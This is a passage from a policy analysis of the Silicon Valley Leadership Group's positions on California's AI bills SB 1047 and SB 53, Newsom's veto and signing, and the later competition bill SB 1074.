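Other opponents had been making the same prediction for months. Fortune (2024) reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had warned of a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses, and that Wiener had accused the firm and the start-up incubator Y Combinator of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements". Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* collected similar warnings, but it addressed an earlier version of the bill and relied partly on the perjury provision that legislators later dropped.

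The consultancy Encina Advisors produced the closest thing to a study. According to CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024), it predicted that uncertainty about liability would cause substantial parts of California's AI industry to close or leave. CalChamber published that summary on 21 August, a day before the last round of amendments, so the study could not have assessed the final text. Neither the August letter nor Thomas's statement cited the study.

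SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody could have measured its impact, but opponents could have estimated the cost of audits and testing and compared it with the $100 million or more that a covered model cost to train. Without such figures, the claim of a chilling effect was plausible for large open models but much weaker for AI companies in general.

### Newsom's reasons and the companies' positions

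In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom gave two main reasons for rejecting the bill. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. It also applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

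SVLG had endorsed both of Newsom's points in May, when it signed a letter that called the compute threshold at once too broad and too narrow and asked legislators to regulate high-risk applications. Newsom's first point is awkward for a business group, though, because it could justify covering more developers. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, replied to the second point that the bill did not restrict basic functions at all. The bill's duties did apply to the whole model regardless of use, but they concerned only the risk of critical harm.

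Newsom disagreed with SVLG's coalitions on other matters. He rejected the view that "there's no problem here to solve", said that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and called for safety protocols with enforceable consequences. The May letter had argued that federal bodies should handle the issue, but Newsom wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act.

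SVLG's position matched that of some of its largest members. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Meta told lawmakers that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), and Google warned that it would hurt the state's standing with the industry. Both were SVLG members, and Google co-chaired its AI working group. SVLG therefore probably heard their objections, but this does not show that they dictated its position.

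Anthropic's support is some evidence against the predictions that SB 1047 would do serious harm, since Anthropic was one of the few companies likely to be subject to its requirements. This evidence is limited because a well-funded developer can afford compliance costs that a smaller rival could not.

### SVLG's influence on the veto

SVLG twice asked for a veto, and Newsom's reasons for vetoing the bill overlapped with arguments the group had endorsed. SVLG may have influenced the decision, but many others also wanted a veto, including members of Congress, former Speaker Nancy Pelosi and several of the largest AI companies. Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on the bill. After the veto, Newsom turned to Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher and start-up founder who had publicly opposed the bill, to help lead work on new guardrails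 (Fortune, 2024).

Newsom seems to have had doubts before either veto request. CalChamber's September letter quoted a warning he gave at a Berkeley symposium earlier that year about the dangers of over-regulating AI. In September he told an audience at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference that SB 1047 would "have a chilling effect on the industry", according to TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence ‘Safety’ Bill*. By then so many opponents were using the phrase "chilling effect" that his use of it cannot be traced to SVLG.

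Newsom's veto message does not name any of the groups that lobbied against the bill. SVLG had access to the governor's staff, and its opposition may have helped show that the bill's opponents were not limited to the companies that build frontier models. Nothing in the public record shows that Newsom would have signed the bill if SVLG had not opposed it.

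## SB 53 and later technology bills, 2025 and 2026

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 led to a second bill within months. SB 53, also by Wiener, dropped the earlier bill's safety standard and mainly required developers to disclose how they manage risk. SVLG opposed it too, but Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

### The working group's reports

After the veto, Newsom commissioned the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to advise the state. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group released a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June.

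The group's approach was "trust but verify". Developers know the most about what their models can do, so the group wanted them to share their risk assessments with policymakers and outside experts. It compared the danger of secrecy to the tobacco industry hiding what it knew about lung cancer, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September. The group also recommended incident reporting, stronger whistleblower protection and independent evaluation of models.

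The group was cautious about using simple thresholds to decide which companies to cover. It thought training compute worked best as a first filter, if legislators used it at all, and it warned against thresholds based on a developer's size because small companies can build powerful models. A press release on the California State Senate website quotes the group's finding that evidence of models helping novices with weapons of mass destruction had grown even since the March draft.

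Thomas welcomed the draft on the day it came out. In *Statement from Ahmad Thomas, CEO of SVLG*, he thanked Newsom for convening the experts, called on industry and policymakers to "collaborate closely" and predicted a strong role for evidence-based policymaking. He did not endorse any of the experts' proposals, so the statement did not commit SVLG to supporting a bill based on them.

### What SB 53 requires

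The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) describes an early, smaller version of the bill that protected whistleblowers and created a consortium to plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047. The committee received no timely opposition before its April hearing, and the Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May. Wiener added the transparency rules on 8 July, after the working group had finished.

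The final bill defines two tiers of developers. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting its affiliates.

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it uses, how it involves outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The bill does not set a minimum standard for any of these, but the company must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

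Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. Smaller developers need only give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. Companies may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential risk summaries for models they use internally, normally every three months.

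Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, but the theft of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury.

The whistleblower rules protect employees who assess or manage these risks. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the disclosure rules, to the Attorney General or federal authorities. *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, in the San Francisco Public Press, pointed out that the working group had wanted to protect all employees, contractors and third parties.

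A large developer that breaks the disclosure rules or fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

The definition of "catastrophic risk" covers only harm from a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

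This definition leaves out some dangerous uses. The July text covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the final text covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so helping a human hacker probably would not count. In the earlier example, the developer's model sometimes gave users working instructions for breaking into a corporate network. The developer could leave those results out of its transparency report unless its own framework promised more. If the model could carry out a billion-dollar attack by itself, the developer would have to publish a summary of that risk but could still release the model. SB 1047 would have barred the release if the risk was unreasonable.

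### SVLG's registered opposition

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the 16 July hearing, *SB 53* (2025), listed SVLG and Chamber of Progress under "Oppose". The 8 July text before the committee had no revenue threshold, audits or penalty amounts. Wiener agreed at the hearing to add all three, so SVLG had opposed the bill before it contained the audits or the $10 million maximum penalty.

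Legislators then narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", as committee staff put it in September. SVLG was still listed as an opponent.

| | 8 July text | With July committee amendments | 5 September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | None | $100 million | $500 million for the main duties |
| Independent audits | None | Annual, from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | Unspecified | $10 million | $1 million |
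| Changes to the companies covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on these risks |

Some changes after July were less favorable to companies. In the July text, the $10 million maximum applied only to repeated, knowing violations that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A harmless, unknowing mistake, such as publishing a report late, carried a maximum penalty of $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to fix it without a penalty. The September text dropped that grace period and put all violations under the $1 million cap. It also gave some basic reporting duties to frontier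 developers below the revenue threshold, whom the July amendments had exempted. A company could reasonably have disliked either change, but the bill as a whole was much narrower.

SVLG may not have had time to reconsider its position after the amendments. Committee staff cautioned that some advocates "may not have had time to update their positions" because the amendments had gone into print late the previous week. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) marked SVLG's opposition as verified on 9 September, four days after the amendments. This is only weak evidence that SVLG had reviewed the new text, because the same document reprinted a Chamber of Progress letter attacking a $100 million computing-cost threshold that was no longer in the bill.

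SVLG's specific objections are unknown. A search found no letter from SVLG, and the committee analyses do not quote the group. No SVLG speaker appears in CalMatters' transcripts of the July hearing (*Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025) or the September hearing. Chamber of Progress wrote on its own behalf, so its letter does not show what SVLG objected to, and the joint letters SVLG signed in 2024 concerned a bill with very different requirements.

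### Other business groups and AI companies

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association took the milder position of "oppose unless amended". In July they asked Wiener for a long list of changes. Several appeared in the September text, which let developers use their existing model documentation as transparency reports, dropped whistleblower protection for contractors, and removed the Attorney General's power to change which companies the bill covered.

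In September, the three associations still wanted the bill to focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, to make clear that developers were not responsible for models that others had substantially modified, and to give companies 60 days to fix violations. But they thanked Wiener for the improvements.

SVLG may have asked for changes privately or expected other associations to negotiate them, but its registered stance was harder than that of the state's main business lobby. The September analysis also listed Chamber of Progress, the Business Software Alliance and the Consumer Technology Association as outright opponents.

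Anthropic, which would have to comply with the bill, supported it. In a letter quoted by the committee, it wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having adopted similar approaches. It also argued that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic stood to gain from the bill, since its rivals would have to keep up practices it had already adopted, but its letter is evidence that at least one large developer expected to manage the costs.

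Meta, an SVLG member that had opposed SB 1047, called SB 53 "a positive step" towards balanced regulation after Newsom signed it, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. This does not show that Meta had disagreed with SVLG while the bill was pending. At the September hearing, Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked Wiener why the large platforms had not taken a position, and he replied that he could not speak for them. SVLG had therefore taken a firmer public position than some of the companies the bill would affect most.

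### "Undue burdens"

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7 on 12 September. When Newsom signed it, Li, Chayes and Cuéllar said it moved the state towards the "trust but verify" principles in their report, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Li welcomed the bill after opposing Wiener's first one.

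Thomas said in a statement to KQED that SVLG would work with Newsom and legislative leaders so that new laws "don't impose undue burdens on the most innovative companies in the world". He neither welcomed nor attacked SB 53, and he did not name any requirement in it that he considered too burdensome or say what SVLG would change. His words could apply to SB 53 itself, to how the state would enforce it, or to future bills.

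The case that SB 53 imposes an undue burden looks weak. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for one violation cannot exceed 0.2% of that revenue. Committee staff called the approach "very light-touch" because companies choose their own safety standards. The law does impose burdens, including staff time for frequent reports and the legal risk of breaking a promise in a published framework. But Thomas gave no estimate of them, and a company that already publishes most of this material would have less new work.

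New York's Legislature had approved a stricter bill that year, the RAISE Act. As passed, it required incident reports within 72 hours and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York has since lowered the maximum for a first violation to $1 million. California's law has been in force since January 2026.

### A housing bill and federal policy

SVLG opposed Wiener's SB 53 but supported his housing bill, SB 79, in the same session. SVLG reported that Thomas applauded the signing of SB 79.

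SVLG says it blocked harmful AI measures in 2025. Because SB 53 became law, the claim cannot refer to the whole bill, but it could refer to provisions that legislators removed, such as the audits, or to other bills. On 17 October, SVLG briefed its members on the legislative session, including developments in AI.

At the federal level, SVLG commended "the Administration's commitment to accelerating American AI innovation" and praised investment in infrastructure, faster permits for data centres, and more support for workforce training and technology hubs. Those policies would help many of its members whether or not Congress overrode state AI laws, so the praise does not amount to support for federal preemption.

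The May 2024 letter on SB 1047, which favoured leaving the issue to federal bodies, is slightly stronger evidence. But a group can prefer federal rules without wanting to cancel state laws before those rules exist. Anthropic, for example, preferred federal regulation but supported SB 53 because Congress had not acted.

SB 53 partly addresses companies' worry about complying with two sets of rules. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative way to comply if it is at least as strict and addresses catastrophic risk. The bill also stops local governments from writing their own rules on frontier models. However, a federal law that simply removed the state's requirements could leave developers with no equivalent duty.

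### SB 1074 and the largest technology companies

On 18 March 2026, Thomas urged the Legislature to halt SB 1074, which he said would put "sweeping restrictions on the largest technology companies". The dispute concerned competition and business conduct, not AI safety. In *Statement from SVLG CEO Ahmad Thomas on SB 1074*, he objected that the bill would limit how companies offer integrated consumer tools, restrict some acquisitions of start-ups and set new rules for how platforms operate and compete.

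Thomas acknowledged that the bill was meant to help small business owners but argued that it would hurt them. Many use free tools from the large platforms to build products and find customers, and he feared that the platforms would withdraw or weaken those tools. He also warned that the bill could slow investment and drive innovation out of the state. Limits on acquisitions could also affect start-ups, whose founders and investors often hope to sell to a larger company.

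Supporters of rules like these usually argue that a platform's owner can favour its own products over those of businesses that depend on the platform. Suppose a small company sells accounting software through an online marketplace, and the marketplace's owner launches a competing product. If the owner puts its own software at the top of the search results, the small company may lose customers even if its product is better. The owner might also buy a promising rival before it becomes a serious competitor. A ban on such conduct could help some small companies but deprive others of a convenient free service or a profitable sale.

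Thomas wrote that "innovation is not a zero sum game", which is true of the economy as a whole. But small companies and platform owners compete for the top search result, which only one product can occupy. He did not address that conflict or estimate how many small businesses would lose tools they rely on. His argument's strength depends on whether platforms could keep offering integrated tools without unfairly favoring their own products.

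SVLG's members include Google and Meta, which run large platforms, and smaller technology companies that may depend on those platforms, compete with them or hope to sell to them. Thomas presented their interests as aligned. He criticised SB 1074 "as drafted", which left room for a different version, but he asked legislators to stop the bill and proposed no amendments.
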